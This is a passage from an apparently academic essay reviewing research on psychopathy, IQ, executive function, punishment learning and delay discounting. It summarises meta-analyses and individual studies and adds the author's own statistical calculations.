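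The results varied a good deal between studies. An estimated 83 per cent of this variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance (I² = 83%). A rough calculation from the published figures gives the true correlations a standard deviation of about .14, so about two thirds of them lie between -.21 and .07. Sex was the only characteristic of the studies that clearly made a difference to the overall correlation, which was -.19 in samples of women but only -.03 in samples of men. Nobody has a good explanation for this, although Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues suggest that so many of the men were prisoners that their scores may have varied too little to show a link.

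*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) is the largest of the three reviews, covering 143 studies. Across 152 correlations from 34,253 people, psychopathy correlated -.075 with intelligence, with a margin of error from -.10 to -.05. Machiavellianism and narcissism had no clear link with intelligence. Within psychopathy, Factor 2 had a small negative correlation with intelligence and the interpersonal facet had none. Michels considers the overall link between psychopathy and intelligence too small to matter in practice.

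### Why the reviews differ slightly

The small number of studies is a more likely reason why O'Boyle and colleagues found no link than the exclusion of prisoners. They had only 48 samples for three traits, so they could easily have missed a correlation as small as -.07. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found much the same correlation in community samples (-.06) as in prisons and other institutions (-.08). The two later reviews agree almost exactly, but they drew on much the same literature, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

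Michels was also stricter about which studies to include. For example, when a study compared psychopaths with other people, the psychopaths had to score at least 30 on the checklist and the others well below that. Michels separately analysed 32 looser comparisons and found an average correlation of about -.20 with general intelligence. Including them would have moved the overall correlation with general intelligence only to -.09.

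Michels also got a very different result by combining raw scores from seven studies. Across the 966 people, mostly offenders, psychopathy correlated -.32 with IQ, but within most of the studies the correlation was only about -.1. Michels suggests that each study may have covered too narrow a range of psychopathy to show the full link. But for this alone to shrink the correlation from -.32 to -.1, checklist scores within each study would need an implausibly small standard deviation of about 2.4 points on a 40-point scale, compared with 8.1 in the combined data.

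A better explanation is that the studies differed in their average psychopathy and IQ scores. For example, psychopathy might correlate -.1 with IQ in each of two equally large prisons, with standard deviations within each prison of 5.5 for checklist scores and 12 for IQ scores. If the men in one prison average 12 points more on the checklist and 9 points less on the IQ test than the men in the other, the correlation in the combined data will be -.32. Such differences are likely because the seven studies covered groups as different as young offenders, women in prison and detained sex offenders, and did not all use the same IQ test.

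IQ could fall as psychopathy rises and then climb again among the most psychopathic people, and an average correlation might not show it. Michels looked for this pattern in the raw data and found that a straight line fitted almost as well as any curve. The average checklist score in these data was 25, so they included plenty of people near or above the usual cut-off of 30, and those people showed no sign of unusual intelligence.

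### What a correlation of -.07 means

IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. At a correlation of -.07, expected IQ falls by about one point (.07 × 15) for each standard deviation increase in psychopathy. Someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathy therefore has an expected IQ of about 97.9. Psychopathy accounts for only about half of one per cent of the variation in IQ, so people at that level of psychopathy still differ from one another in IQ almost as much as people in general do.

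If both traits follow a bell curve, about 1.6 per cent of people at that level of psychopathy have an IQ above 130, compared with 2.3 per cent of people overall. In a city of a million adults, about 22,750 would be at least two standard deviations above average in psychopathy, and about 340 of them would have an IQ above 130. If the traits were unrelated, about 520 of them would.

Brilliant psychopaths therefore exist, but they are not typical. Those 340 people are enough to support the weak claim that someone can be intelligent without caring about others, provided that at least some of them really lack concern. But high psychopathy is no reason to expect unusual intelligence, and is a very slight reason to expect lower intelligence.

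### How the facets cancel out

A total psychopathy score can hide larger links between its facets and intelligence that run in opposite directions. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues calculated separate correlations for the four facets. The last two columns of the table give the results of the same arithmetic as before, applied to the full IQ correlations.

| Facet | Number of correlations (full IQ) | Full IQ, with margin of error | Verbal IQ | Non-verbal IQ | Expected IQ at two standard deviations above average | Share above 130 |
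|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 11 | .14 (.00 to .28) | -.03 | .05 | 104.2 | 4.1% |
| Affective | 12 | -.16 (-.27 to -.05) | -.18 | -.12 | 95.2 | 0.9% |
| Lifestyle | 11 | -.05 (-.17 to .06) | -.19 | -.17 | 98.5 | 1.8% |
| Antisocial | 6 | -.12 (-.33 to .10) | -.18 | -.20 | 96.4 | 1.2% |

People who charm and manipulate others seem to be slightly more intelligent than average, and people who are callous and remorseless slightly less. These two facets of psychopathy make up Factor 1, where their opposite links with IQ largely cancel out. If the facets count equally and correlate .40 with each other, as they did in the sample of London men in *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* (Kavish, Bergstrøm et al., 2020), their sum will correlate with IQ at (.14 - .16) / √(2 + 2 × .40), or about -.01. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues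 found .01 for Factor 1. Adding all four facets in the same way, with the overlaps from the London sample, gives -.06, close to the -.07 they found for total scores.

The same figures give a rough IQ estimate for the charming, callous schemer described earlier. If he is two standard deviations above average on both facets, his expected IQ is about 99.6, compared with about 92 for an equally callous man of average charm. The schemer is the better match for a capable agent that does not care about others, and on these figures his intelligence is about average.

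### Why charm might go with a higher IQ

Verbal skill may explain the positive correlation. Someone who talks well can lie more convincingly, and is more likely to keep manipulating people if it works. In *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*, prisoners with higher interpersonal scores also did better on verbal tests of executive function. Alternatively, the correlation may come from how raters score glib charm. They rely partly on an interview, and may judge a fluent man charming but an equally manipulative, inarticulate man merely dishonest.

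Both explanations predict that the interpersonal facet will correlate most strongly with verbal intelligence. But in the meta-analysis it correlated -.03 with verbal IQ and .05 with non-verbal IQ, and neither figure was reliably different from zero. These results also cast doubt on the facet's .14 correlation with full IQ. Full IQ combines verbal and non-verbal ability, so if the two correlate at about .6, the facet's correlation with full IQ should be about .01. The higher figure must come partly from differences in which studies were used for each correlation. The affective facet's results are consistent, since its verbal and non-verbal correlations imply about -.17 for full IQ and the reported figure is -.16.

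Boldness also correlated positively with full IQ, at .15, in six samples that mostly relied on questionnaires, so interviewers' impressions could not have produced the result. Bold people may do better on tests because they are calm, and the interpersonal facet captures some boldness. But this correlation has the same weakness as the one for charm, because boldness correlated with verbal and non-verbal IQ at only .06 and .05.

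Another possibility is that the interpersonal facet is merely unaffected by whatever lowers the IQ scores associated with the other facets. Less intelligent people are more likely to commit crimes and behave aggressively, and *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* reports no significant correlation between the interpersonal facet and any of the aggressive behaviours studied. This would explain why charming people are not less intelligent than average, but not why they would be more intelligent. The safest reading is that manipulative people have ordinary intelligence. That is enough to count against the compensatory hypothesis, which predicts that they are less intelligent than other people.

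### Callousness and lower scores

The affective facet, the part of psychopathy closest to lacking concern for others, is the only facet with a reliably negative correlation with each of full, verbal and non-verbal IQ. This complicates the use of psychopathy as a model of a capable, uncaring agent. But the correlation is small. Each additional standard deviation of callousness goes with an IQ about 2.4 points lower, so many callous people still have above-average intelligence.

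The correlation does not show that a lack of concern harms thinking. Callous people may tend to have other traits that go with a low IQ, such as impulsiveness. Raters may also mistake a man who cannot find the words to express remorse for one who feels none. But the correlation with non-verbal IQ is nearly as strong, so a poor vocabulary is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Other measures of callousness give weaker results. In six samples, questionnaire scores for impulsive antisociality, or for meanness and disinhibition, had an average correlation of only -.06 with full IQ, though these scores mix callousness with impulsiveness. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research, found a correlation of -.24 between IQ and sadism in 701 people. But sadists enjoy other people's pain, so they are not indifferent to how others feel.

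### From age 8 to age 48

Most studies measure IQ and psychopathy at about the same time, so a low IQ score could result from the life a psychopathic person has led. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues point out that people who miss school through truancy, suspension or prison may lose some of the gain in IQ that education brings. Kavish and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using data from a long-running study of boys from a working-class area of London. The boys took a vocabulary test and a test of reasoning about visual patterns at age 8. Forty years later, researchers scored 292 of them on a 12-item version of Hare's checklist.

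Childhood IQ correlated -.24 with the total psychopathy score, -.19 with the affective facet, -.19 with the lifestyle facet and -.26 with the antisocial facet. The boys' social class made little difference. The researchers had expected a positive correlation for the interpersonal facet but found -.07, which was not reliably different from zero. With 292 men, the margin of error runs from about -.18 to .05, so the result conflicts with the .14 in the meta-analysis. But most of these men scored close to zero on the interpersonal facet, and a link is hard to detect when scores vary so little.

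The London results also help separate callousness from impulsive and antisocial conduct. The affective facet correlated .61 with Factor 2, which correlated -.26 with IQ. The correlation between callousness and IQ shrinks from -.19 to about -.04 among men with equal Factor 2 scores, while the correlation between Factor 2 and IQ is still about -.19 among equally callous men. Callous men in this sample therefore had lower childhood IQs mainly because they also tended to be impulsive and antisocial.

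The meta-analysis fits this explanation less well. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of -.09 between Factor 2 and full IQ, which is too small to account for the affective facet's -.16. If the two overlap as much as they did in London, adjusting for Factor 2 leaves a correlation of about -.13 between the affective facet and IQ. But the Factor 2 figure is based on 59 correlations and the affective figure on only 12, so the adjustment relies on results from largely different groups of people. A study that measured all the facets and IQ in one large sample would be far more convincing than either calculation.

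The men in the London study were all white and from one part of the city. Their psychopathy scores averaged 3.5 out of a possible 24, and the highest was 17, so the results mostly concern differences between ordinary men, few of whom were anywhere near psychopathic. A childhood test also cannot show that low intelligence causes psychopathic traits, since the same genes or upbringing could affect both.

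### What IQ scores leave out

The evidence on total scores is fairly solid, but each facet result comes from only 6 to 12 correlations, so one or two new studies could change it. The 12 correlations for the affective facet also varied greatly, with an I² of 83 per cent.

Studies of prisoners may also underestimate the link if prisoners' psychopathy scores vary too little. If the true correlation were -.20, a sample with half the normal spread of scores would show only about -.10. But nobody has established that prison samples are this uniform, and Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues think they probably vary more than community samples in Factor 2 traits. Prison samples may also miss the cleverest psychopaths. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* found that young people with higher IQs were less often rearrested for serious crimes, and suggests that they may be harder to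 catch. However, community samples should include some of the psychopaths missing from prison samples, and they give almost the same average correlation.

Many studies use short IQ tests, which are less precise and so make correlations look weaker than they are. This imprecision is unlikely to hide a strong link, because Michels accepted only measures with a reliability of at least .60, where 1 would mean no random error. Even if every IQ test and psychopathy measure had only just met that standard, the true correlation would be about -.13, and someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathy would have an expected IQ of about 96.

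A more serious limit is that IQ is not the same as strategic competence. Research on whether intelligence keeps psychopathic people out of trouble is inconsistent. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues cite one study in which more intelligent psychopathic people committed more violent offences, and another that found no link between IQ and offending among people with high psychopathy scores. They also left tests of working memory out of their analysis. Someone could therefore have an ordinary IQ score in any of these studies and still be unable to keep a plan in mind or resist a temptation that would ruin it.

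## Planning, self-control and working memory on laboratory tests

Psychologists measure executive function with short tasks in which people have to hold back a response, plan ahead, switch rules or keep something in mind. Most studies of psychopathy use "cold" tests, which have no emotional content and nothing to win or lose. These tests measure whether psychopathic people have the basic abilities that planning requires, but not how fear or temptation might affect those abilities.

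### Four tests

The stop-signal task measures inhibition. An arrow appears on a screen, and the person presses the left or right button to match it. On some trials a tone follows the arrow, which means the person must not press. Delfin, Andiné and colleagues (2018) gave Swedish prisoners a version in which the computer adjusts the delay before the tone until the person manages to stop about half the time (*Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders*). The computer then estimates how long the person needs to stop, which averaged about a fifth of a second. In the similar go/no-go task, people press a button for a common symbol and do nothing for a rarer one, so they hold back a response they have not yet begun.

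Tower tests measure planning. In the Swedish study, the men moved coloured balls to match a target pattern in as few moves as possible. The hardest problems took five moves, and the men were encouraged not to start until they felt sure of the whole solution. The computer recorded how long they waited before the first move and how many problems they solved in the minimum number of moves.

Card sorting measures shifting, the ability to drop one approach and take up another. In the Wisconsin version, people match cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner tells them only whether each choice is right, not which rule to use. After a run of correct choices, the rule changes without warning. The most informative score is how often the person keeps using the old rule.

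The n-back task measures working memory. Letters appear one at a time, and in the 2-back version the person responds whenever a letter matches the one two places earlier. In the sequence K, T, K, the second K is a match. The person has to remember the last two letters and replace the older one each time a new letter appears.

No test isolates a single ability. For example, card sorting also requires memory, and a Tower problem requires the restraint not to move the first ball that looks promising.

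### How large the deficits are

*Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart, Schmidt and Mier, 2024) pooled 50 studies of 5,694 adults from 12 countries. In the table, a negative *d* means that people higher in psychopathy did worse. The last column shows where the average person higher in psychopathy would rank among people lower in psychopathy, if scores follow a bell curve.

| Ability | Studies | *d* | Margin of error | Percentile |
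|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests together | 45 | -0.23 | -0.36 to -0.11 | 41st |
| Inhibition | 29 | -0.20 | -0.34 to -0.06 | 42nd |
| Planning | 11 | -0.50 | -0.79 to -0.21 | 31st |
| Shifting | 24 | -0.12 | -0.28 to 0.04 | 45th |
| Working memory | 10 | -0.13 | -0.28 to 0.01 | 45th |

Planning showed the largest deficit. The average member of the more psychopathic group would plan worse than 69 per cent of the comparison group. The results for shifting and working memory were not statistically significant.

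The true planning deficit is probably smaller than reported. Small studies give erratic results, but their errors should fall evenly on both sides of the true value. Burghart and colleagues found instead that small studies tended to show larger deficits, both for planning and for all tests together. Publication bias would produce this pattern, because a study of 30 people that finds a striking deficit is likely to be published, while one of the same size that finds nothing may not be. Burghart and colleagues conclude that psychopathy does not involve a severe general failure of executive function.

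### Disinhibition, boldness and meanness

The results differ greatly between traits, which the overall figures don't show. The next table gives *d* for three traits measured by questionnaires and for the two factors measured by scales like the PCL-R. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

| Trait | All tests | Inhibition | Planning | Shifting | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
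| Disinhibition | -0.29* | -0.29* | -0.46* | -0.15 | -0.34* |
| Boldness | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.27* |
| Meanness | -0.05 | -0.06 | -0.11 | 0.09 | -0.05 |
| Factor 1 | -0.18 | -0.19 | -0.39* | 0.05 | -0.15* |
| Factor 2 | -0.23* | -0.23 | -0.52* | 0.02 | -0.21* |

On the questionnaires, disinhibited people do worse, and bold people do as well as others or slightly better. Maes and Brazil (*No clear evidence for a positive association*, 2013) suggest caution about any such advantage, since unemotional people may be less anxious during a test, which would raise their scores without making them better planners.

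Meanness matters most for the comparison with a capable, uncaring agent. Its five results are all close to zero, none is statistically significant, and the one for shifting is slightly positive. Burghart and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that disinhibition "(and meanness)" went consistently with deficits in every ability, which their results do not support for meanness.

Mean people tend to be disinhibited, and this alone should link meanness to some planning deficit. If the two traits correlate at .40, as in Patrick's data, the planning deficit for disinhibition would produce a *d* of about -0.18 for meanness. The observed *d* is -0.11, so among equally disinhibited people, the meaner ones seem to plan about as well as the rest. But the margin of error runs from -0.42 to 0.20, so a real deficit could still exist.

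The planning figures for the three traits also come from only five studies. In the largest, by Lantrip and colleagues, 501 people rated their own planning on a questionnaire instead of taking a planning test. People who admit to carelessness on one questionnaire will probably admit to it on another, so this study may exaggerate the link between disinhibition and poor planning. The other four used mazes, in which people trace a path without entering dead ends. Two of those four may share participants, since both gave the same maze test to American adults outside prison, and both samples were 42 per cent women with an average age of about 27.

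Burghart and colleagues also found larger deficits in samples with more women, which is consistent with the stronger link between psychopathy and low IQ among women. However, Lantrip's study and another large study both used self-ratings, and about half of the participants in each were women, so some of this difference may come from the questionnaires.

### Callous prisoners and the Tower Test

The checklist results are less favourable to callous people. Factor 1, which combines charm with callousness, was associated with worse planning (*d* = -0.39), almost as strongly as Factor 2 was. An average person in a group high on Factor 1 would plan better than about 35% of a group low on it.

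This result comes from only three studies, and its margin of error runs from -0.77 to -0.02. Overlap between the factors may also explain much of the result. If the factors correlate at .50, the deficit for Factor 2 would by itself produce a *d* of about -0.25 for Factor 1.

Newer evidence from 811 imprisoned men points to a much smaller deficit. The sample is nearly as large as the combined sample of 883 in the eight checklist studies of planning that Burghart and colleagues found. Rodriguez and colleagues found that no factor or facet reliably predicted the men's scores on the Tower Test. Their analysis adjusts each factor for the other, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the unadjusted deficits. If the factors again correlate .50, *d* is about -0.17 for Factor 1 and -0.18 for Factor 2. Both deficits are less than half the size of the pooled estimates, as one would expect if publication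 bias had inflated the pooled estimates.

Men with higher Factor 1 scores did better on other tests. They thought of more words beginning with a given letter and explained proverbs more abstractly. They were also quicker to name the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour, which requires suppressing the habit of reading the word.

The interpersonal facet of psychopathy, which covers charm and manipulation, accounts for this advantage. Among men with equal scores on the other facets, each additional standard deviation on this facet went with about 0.3 standard deviations more verbal fluency. More callous men tended to do slightly worse on the fluency and proverb tests, but neither result remained significant after correction for the number of links tested. All the tests on which manipulative men did better involve words, and these men also scored higher on a vocabulary test, so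 their advantage may reflect better verbal skills rather than more self-control.

Men with higher scores on the antisocial facet did worse on proverbs and on both measures of inhibition, by about 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in their facet score. All these links are weak. Age and the four facets together explained about 7 per cent of the variation in verbal fluency and between 1 and 3 per cent in the other scores.

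### Acting before thinking

Impulsive people might start a Tower problem too soon, even if they eventually solve it. Delfin and colleagues tested this on 214 violent offenders aged 18 to 25. The men thought for an average of six seconds before starting a five-move problem. Those with higher lifestyle or antisocial facet scores thought for less time, though the evidence was weaker for the antisocial facet.

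Men who scored higher on the affective, lifestyle or antisocial facet also solved fewer problems. These results were statistically significant, but in a second analysis the data fitted no link slightly better than a real one. The finding about thinking time is therefore more secure than any finding about success. It is still hard to interpret, because the researchers did not record how long the men paused after the first move. Some may have started quickly and worked out the rest as they went along.

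Callous people may also rush. Delfin and colleagues describe a study by Bagshaw's team in which both factors were associated with shorter planning times, Factor 1 more strongly. That study had only 27 offenders. The Swedish study was larger, but its participants averaged only 0.9 out of 8 on the interpersonal facet, so it would have had difficulty detecting any effect of charm.

Delfin and colleagues found no link between any psychopathy facet and performance on the stop-signal task. They gave the task last in a long series of tests, and 53 men did not produce a valid score, perhaps because they were distracted or had lost patience. If the most impulsive men were the most likely to have invalid scores, the analysis excluded the men most relevant to the question.

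*Psychopathy and response inhibition* (Gillespie, Lee and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence on stopping. Across 17 studies of stop-signal and go/no-go tasks, with 1,394 people, psychopathy correlated -.143 with performance. Someone above average in psychopathy therefore has about a 55 per cent chance of being below average at stopping. Without the strongest result, the correlation drops to about -.10. A study needs about 300 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of -.143, and the typical study had only about a one in five chance, so it is unsurprising that individual studies contradict one another.

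Gillespie and colleagues found that interpersonal and affective traits did not clearly differ from lifestyle and antisocial traits in their relation to inhibition. This seems to conflict with the differences Burghart and colleagues found between disinhibition, boldness and meanness. But Gillespie and colleagues had too little data to analyse those three traits separately, so their result does not show that meanness impairs inhibition.

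### Do successful psychopaths have better self-control?

Gillespie and colleagues found nearly identical correlations between psychopathy and inhibition in criminal samples (-.137) and non-criminal ones (-.135). If self-control keeps some psychopaths out of prison, psychopathy should have little or no link with poor inhibition among people without criminal records. The finding is only weak evidence against this idea because the figure for criminal samples is very uncertain, with a margin of error from -.34 to .07.

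The idea draws most of its support from a 2001 study by Ishikawa and colleagues, which found that psychopathic men with no convictions did better at card sorting than either convicted psychopaths or people with low psychopathy scores. Some writers took this as a sign that Factor 1 goes with superior executive function. Maes and Brazil object that the study used only one test of executive function and compared whole groups. The convicted and unconvicted psychopaths had similar Factor 1 scores but differed on Factor 2, so Factor 1 cannot explain why one group did better.

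Maes and Brazil then looked for studies that had tested the link directly and found 11, with 721 participants. In a small majority, people high on Factor 1 did better, but most of the differences were too small to be reliable. Results from the larger studies since then have been broadly similar, except that manipulative people seem to do well on verbal tests.

### Psychopathy or the problems that come with it

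Antisocial people in general do worse on these tests than psychopathic people do. A 2000 review by Morgan and Lilienfeld found that antisocial people scored 0.62 standard deviations below others, while the gap for psychopathy alone was 0.29. *Executive functioning in antisocial behavior* (Jansen and Franse, 2024) updated that review with 133 newer studies and found a gap of 0.42 for antisocial people. The newer studies compared 9,318 antisocial people, many of them children with conduct problems, with 11,738 others.

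The gap shrank to almost zero (0.06) when the comparison group had the same psychiatric problems as the antisocial group, such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), addiction or psychosis. Much of the weakness may therefore come from these disorders, which are common among offenders. The same could be true of psychopathic prisoners, many of whom have a history of addiction.

This comparison may remove too much, because impulsiveness is a symptom of ADHD, and matching people for ADHD also makes them more alike in impulsiveness. All the studies that matched people for ADHD were of young people. Only 37 of the 1,238 results in the review came from groups described as psychopathic or callous, and those groups did not do clearly better or worse than other antisocial people.

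Results also depend on the test used. In Jansen and Franse's review, antisocial people scored 0.83 standard deviations below comparison groups on a maze test but only 0.15 below on the Tower of London, although few studies used either. Haste may lower scores more on mazes, where a careless line into a dead end immediately counts as an error. This could help explain why disinhibited people planned badly in the questionnaire studies, most of which used mazes, while antisocial prisoners did almost as well as other prisoners on the Tower Test.

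### What these tests leave out

Poor scores on these tests do not correspond closely to the behaviour that makes psychopaths look like bad planners. In the study of 811 prisoners, men who scored high on the lifestyle facet did not do badly on tests of inhibition, even though impulsivity is one of the items in that facet. If anything, men with higher lifestyle scores named ink colours slightly faster than other men with the same antisocial scores, though the difference was not reliable.

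One reason is that "impulsive" covers several largely unrelated things. Gillespie and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Strickland and Johnson urged psychologists to abandon the concept of impulsivity, pointing out that inhibition on laboratory tasks is largely uncorrelated with willingness to wait for a reward. For example, someone who can cancel a button press within a fifth of a second may still spend all their wages on payday.

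A Tower problem also does not require people to choose their own goals and keep to them for years. The would-be athlete in Wonderly's example and the man who robbed a petrol station might both solve every five-move problem in the test. Failure is somewhat more informative than success, because a person who cannot think five moves ahead will probably struggle to carry out an elaborate fraud.

The near-zero results for meanness are therefore good evidence that callous people can usually plan when someone sets them a problem, but much weaker evidence that they plan well for themselves. Because cold tests give people nothing to gain or lose, the results also barely test Damasio's theory, which predicts that people who feel little will choose badly when something is at stake.

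## Learning from punishment and valuing the future

Psychopathic people plan only modestly worse than others on tests with nothing at stake. But the man who robbed a petrol station had a lot to lose. Psychologists have added wins, losses and delays to their tasks to find out whether psychopathic people choose badly when the result matters to them.

### Betting against worsening odds

In 1987 the psychologist Joseph Newman and his colleagues had prisoners play a card game for small sums. Players turned over one card at a time from a pack of 100, won or lost the same stake on each, and could quit at any time. Nine of the first ten cards won, then eight of the next ten, and so on until the last ten all lost. A player who stopped after 40 or 50 cards would be 20 stakes ahead, while one who played the whole pack would finish 10 behind. Psychopathic men kept playing longer than other prisoners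 and lost more of their winnings. But when the researchers displayed a running record of results and made everyone wait five seconds between cards, the psychopathic men stopped about as early as the rest.

Newman explained this with the response modulation hypothesis, which holds that once a psychopathic person is pursuing a goal, his attention stays on it and he misses signals that would make other people stop and reconsider. *Abnormal Structural Correlates of Response Perseveration in Individuals With Psychopathy* gives the same explanation for perseveration, the habit of repeating an action after it is no longer rewarded. The hypothesis implies that psychopathic people should avoid losses fairly well when they have nothing to gain. Arnett, Smith and Newman (1997) report roughly this pattern, with difficulty in avoiding losses of money largely confined to tasks in which psychopathic people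 can also win some.

The effect of the pause suggests that the men could understand the odds but did not stop to consider them. It also counts against the idea that they liked gambling more than money, though not decisively, because a five-second wait after every card makes the game duller and a thrill-seeker might quit sooner out of boredom.

*The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy* (Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) pooled 94 samples with 7,340 participants and found a correlation of .20 between psychopathy and difficulty in adjusting a dominant response. Someone above average in psychopathy therefore has about a 56 per cent chance of being worse than average at this. The difficulty appeared on both emotional and neutral tasks, which Newman's hypothesis predicts but a simple lack of fear would not explain.

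However, Smith and Lilienfeld also found signs of publication bias, so the true correlation may be smaller, and they concluded that the hypothesis conflicts with too many replicated findings to explain psychopathy as a whole. Its defenders reply that Smith and Lilienfeld confuse the theory with the tasks used to test it. The deficit extended to both main dimensions of psychopathy, which is evidence against the idea that callous people are free of it. But the two dimensions overlap, so callous people might have the deficit only because many of them are also impulsive.

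### Learning what not to do

A rival explanation is that psychopathic people learn poorly from punishment itself. In 2004 James Blair and his colleagues tested this with eight numbers that appeared on a screen one at a time, ten times each. Pressing a key won 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points for four of the numbers and lost the same amounts for the other four. Players had to learn by trial and error which numbers to leave alone. Someone who pressed for every number would end up with no points.

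Psychopathic offenders learned to press for the winning numbers as well as other offenders did, and both groups missed fewer chances when the prize was larger. But the psychopathic offenders pressed for the losing numbers more often. Psychologists call this a passive avoidance error, because the right response is to do nothing. The other offenders made fewer of these errors when the loss was larger, but the psychopathic offenders did not.

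Indifference to the game cannot easily explain this pattern, because a man who did not care about points would also have been careless about winning them. The result looks more like a fault in learning, and *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* (2019) mentions a computer model that reproduced psychopathic offenders' performance by weakening the link between a stimulus and its punishment. Newman's hypothesis also fits, because players intent on winning may not notice what they are losing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test whether psychopathic people still learn poorly when they have nothing to win.

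A later study also casts doubt on this well-known finding. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* (2013) repeated the task with violent offenders who had antisocial personality disorder, with and without psychopathy, and with men who had no convictions. Both groups of offenders tended to press for losing numbers more often than the other men, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .06). The size of the loss had no clear effect on any group, including the men without convictions. The study therefore did not reproduce Blair's most striking result, though with only 65 men in the analysis, it could have missed a real effect.

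*Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* (2022) examines a process more basic than learning. An unpleasant cue normally makes people hesitate to approach something, even when the cue is irrelevant to the choice. Violent offenders with stronger psychopathic tendencies hesitated less. But the offenders as a group did not differ reliably from the comparison group, and the sample was again small.

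People can also fail to learn from punishment while disliking it as much as anyone. *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (2021), which is not about psychopathy, describes a game in which two actions earned points, but one also triggered a signal followed by a loss. Some players kept choosing that action because they had not worked out that it caused the loss. Similarly, a prisoner who keeps returning to jail may hate it but blame bad luck or an informer for being there.

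### Gambling tasks

The Iowa Gambling Task, which Damasio's group designed to test his theory of bodily markers, makes this kind of learning harder. Players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose $1,250 in every ten cards, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card but lose $250 in every ten, for a net gain of $250. Most players gradually shift to the $50 decks. If psychopathic people lack the feelings that mark an option as bad, they should keep choosing the $100 decks.

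Garcia cited a result of this kind as evidence that psychopathic people seldom deliberate, but other results are less clear. West, Psederska and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying distinct profiles of impulsivity for the four facets of psychopathy*, gave the Iowa task to Bulgarian adults but dropped it from their main analysis because it added little to the other measures. They kept the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which people see how many boxes are red and how many are blue, then guess which colour of box hides a token. Callousness was very weakly linked to choosing the likelier colour less often (a standardised coefficient of -.10, on much the same scale as a correlation).

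*Higher Trait Psychopathy Is Associated with Increased Risky Decision-Making* (2017) reports that people with more psychopathic traits kept taking risks as the returns diminished, much like Newman's card players. The results pointed more towards poor use of feedback or weak control than towards the unusual activity in the brain's reward system that the researchers had expected. In another experiment outside prison, people high in psychopathy made marginally better risky choices than others. Gambling tasks therefore provide some evidence that psychopathic people are slow to change their choices when results worsen, but little that they are bad at judging odds they can see.

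### What a later reward is worth

Many of the choices that ruin psychopathic people's lives involve time as well as risk. Psychologists measure how people value the future by offering them a smaller sum now or a larger one later. Most people want extra money for waiting, and the standard formula for how much a delayed reward is worth to them today is

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the amount, D is the delay in days and k is the person's discount rate. A higher k means less patience. The table gives today's value of $1,000 at three rates.

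| Discount rate (k) | In 30 days | In one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $971 | $733 | $354 |
| 0.004 | $893 | $407 | $120 |
| 0.02 | $625 | $120 | $27 |

Real people differ by about this much. *Value preference in forensic population* (Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of convicted offenders. In one study, from New Zealand, people without convictions said on average that $1,000 now was worth the same as $2,520 in a year, which implies a k of about 0.004. Prisoners wanted $8,183, which implies a k of about 0.02. The difference was unusually large, but most of the studies that compared offenders with other people found offenders less patient.

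In the long-running study of London boys, researchers asked the men at 18 whether they would rather have £10 now or £20 in a year, and asked them similar questions at 32 and 48. Anyone who takes the £10 has a daily discount rate (k) above about 0.0027. The less patient men had slightly more convictions, even after the researchers allowed for IQ, family income and other influences.

However, most offenders are not psychopathic. Impatience may also be reasonable for someone who is in debt or doubts that the money will arrive, and some researchers regard it as an evolved response to a dangerous or unpredictable life.

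### Hosking's prisoners

The best-known study of psychopathy and delayed rewards is *Disrupted Prefrontal Regulation of Striatal Subjective Value Signals in Psychopathy* (Hosking, Kastman and colleagues, 2017). The researchers took a mobile brain scanner to two medium-security prisons in Wisconsin and scanned 49 men as they chose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later. The smaller sums ranged from $5 to $40, and the larger ones were 1 to 50 per cent higher but came two to four weeks later.

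In the more psychopathic men, activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, rose more strongly with the value of a reward. In these men, it was also less closely connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region whose damage Eslinger and Damasio had linked to reckless decisions. Men had more convictions if their prefrontal cortex seemed to regulate the nucleus accumbens less.

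Joshua Buckholtz, the senior researcher, called psychopaths "people who make bad decisions" in Harvard Gazette's *When brains overvalue immediate rewards* (2017) and compared them to compulsive overeaters. He also suggested that their weak prefrontal connections hamper "mental time-travel", the ability that Kennett and Matthews think psychopaths lack.

But the men's choices do not support him. As Sebalo and colleagues point out, the study found no direct link between psychopathy and how steeply the men discounted delayed money. A sample of 49 has a little more than a one in four chance of detecting a correlation of .20, so a modest link could still exist. But the evidence that these psychopathic men overvalued immediate rewards comes from their brain scans, not their choices.

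The scans also leave it unclear which psychopathic traits matter. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* (2020) reports that Hosking's team attributed their findings mainly to interpersonal and affective traits. But in an earlier study with Buckholtz as lead author, *Mesolimbic dopamine reward system hypersensitivity in individuals with psychopathic traits* (2010), impulsive and antisocial traits predicted a stronger response to reward.

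### Are callous people impatient?

Two recent studies of choices about money separate callousness from impulsiveness better than the brain scans do, but they disagree. West and colleagues interviewed 479 adults, more than half of them former drug users, using a short version of Hare's psychopathy checklist. Higher scores on all four facets were associated with steeper discounting of future rewards. The coefficients were .15 for the interpersonal facet, .12 for the affective, .13 for the lifestyle and .11 for the antisocial. On these figures, callous or charming people are about as impatient as irresponsible ones.

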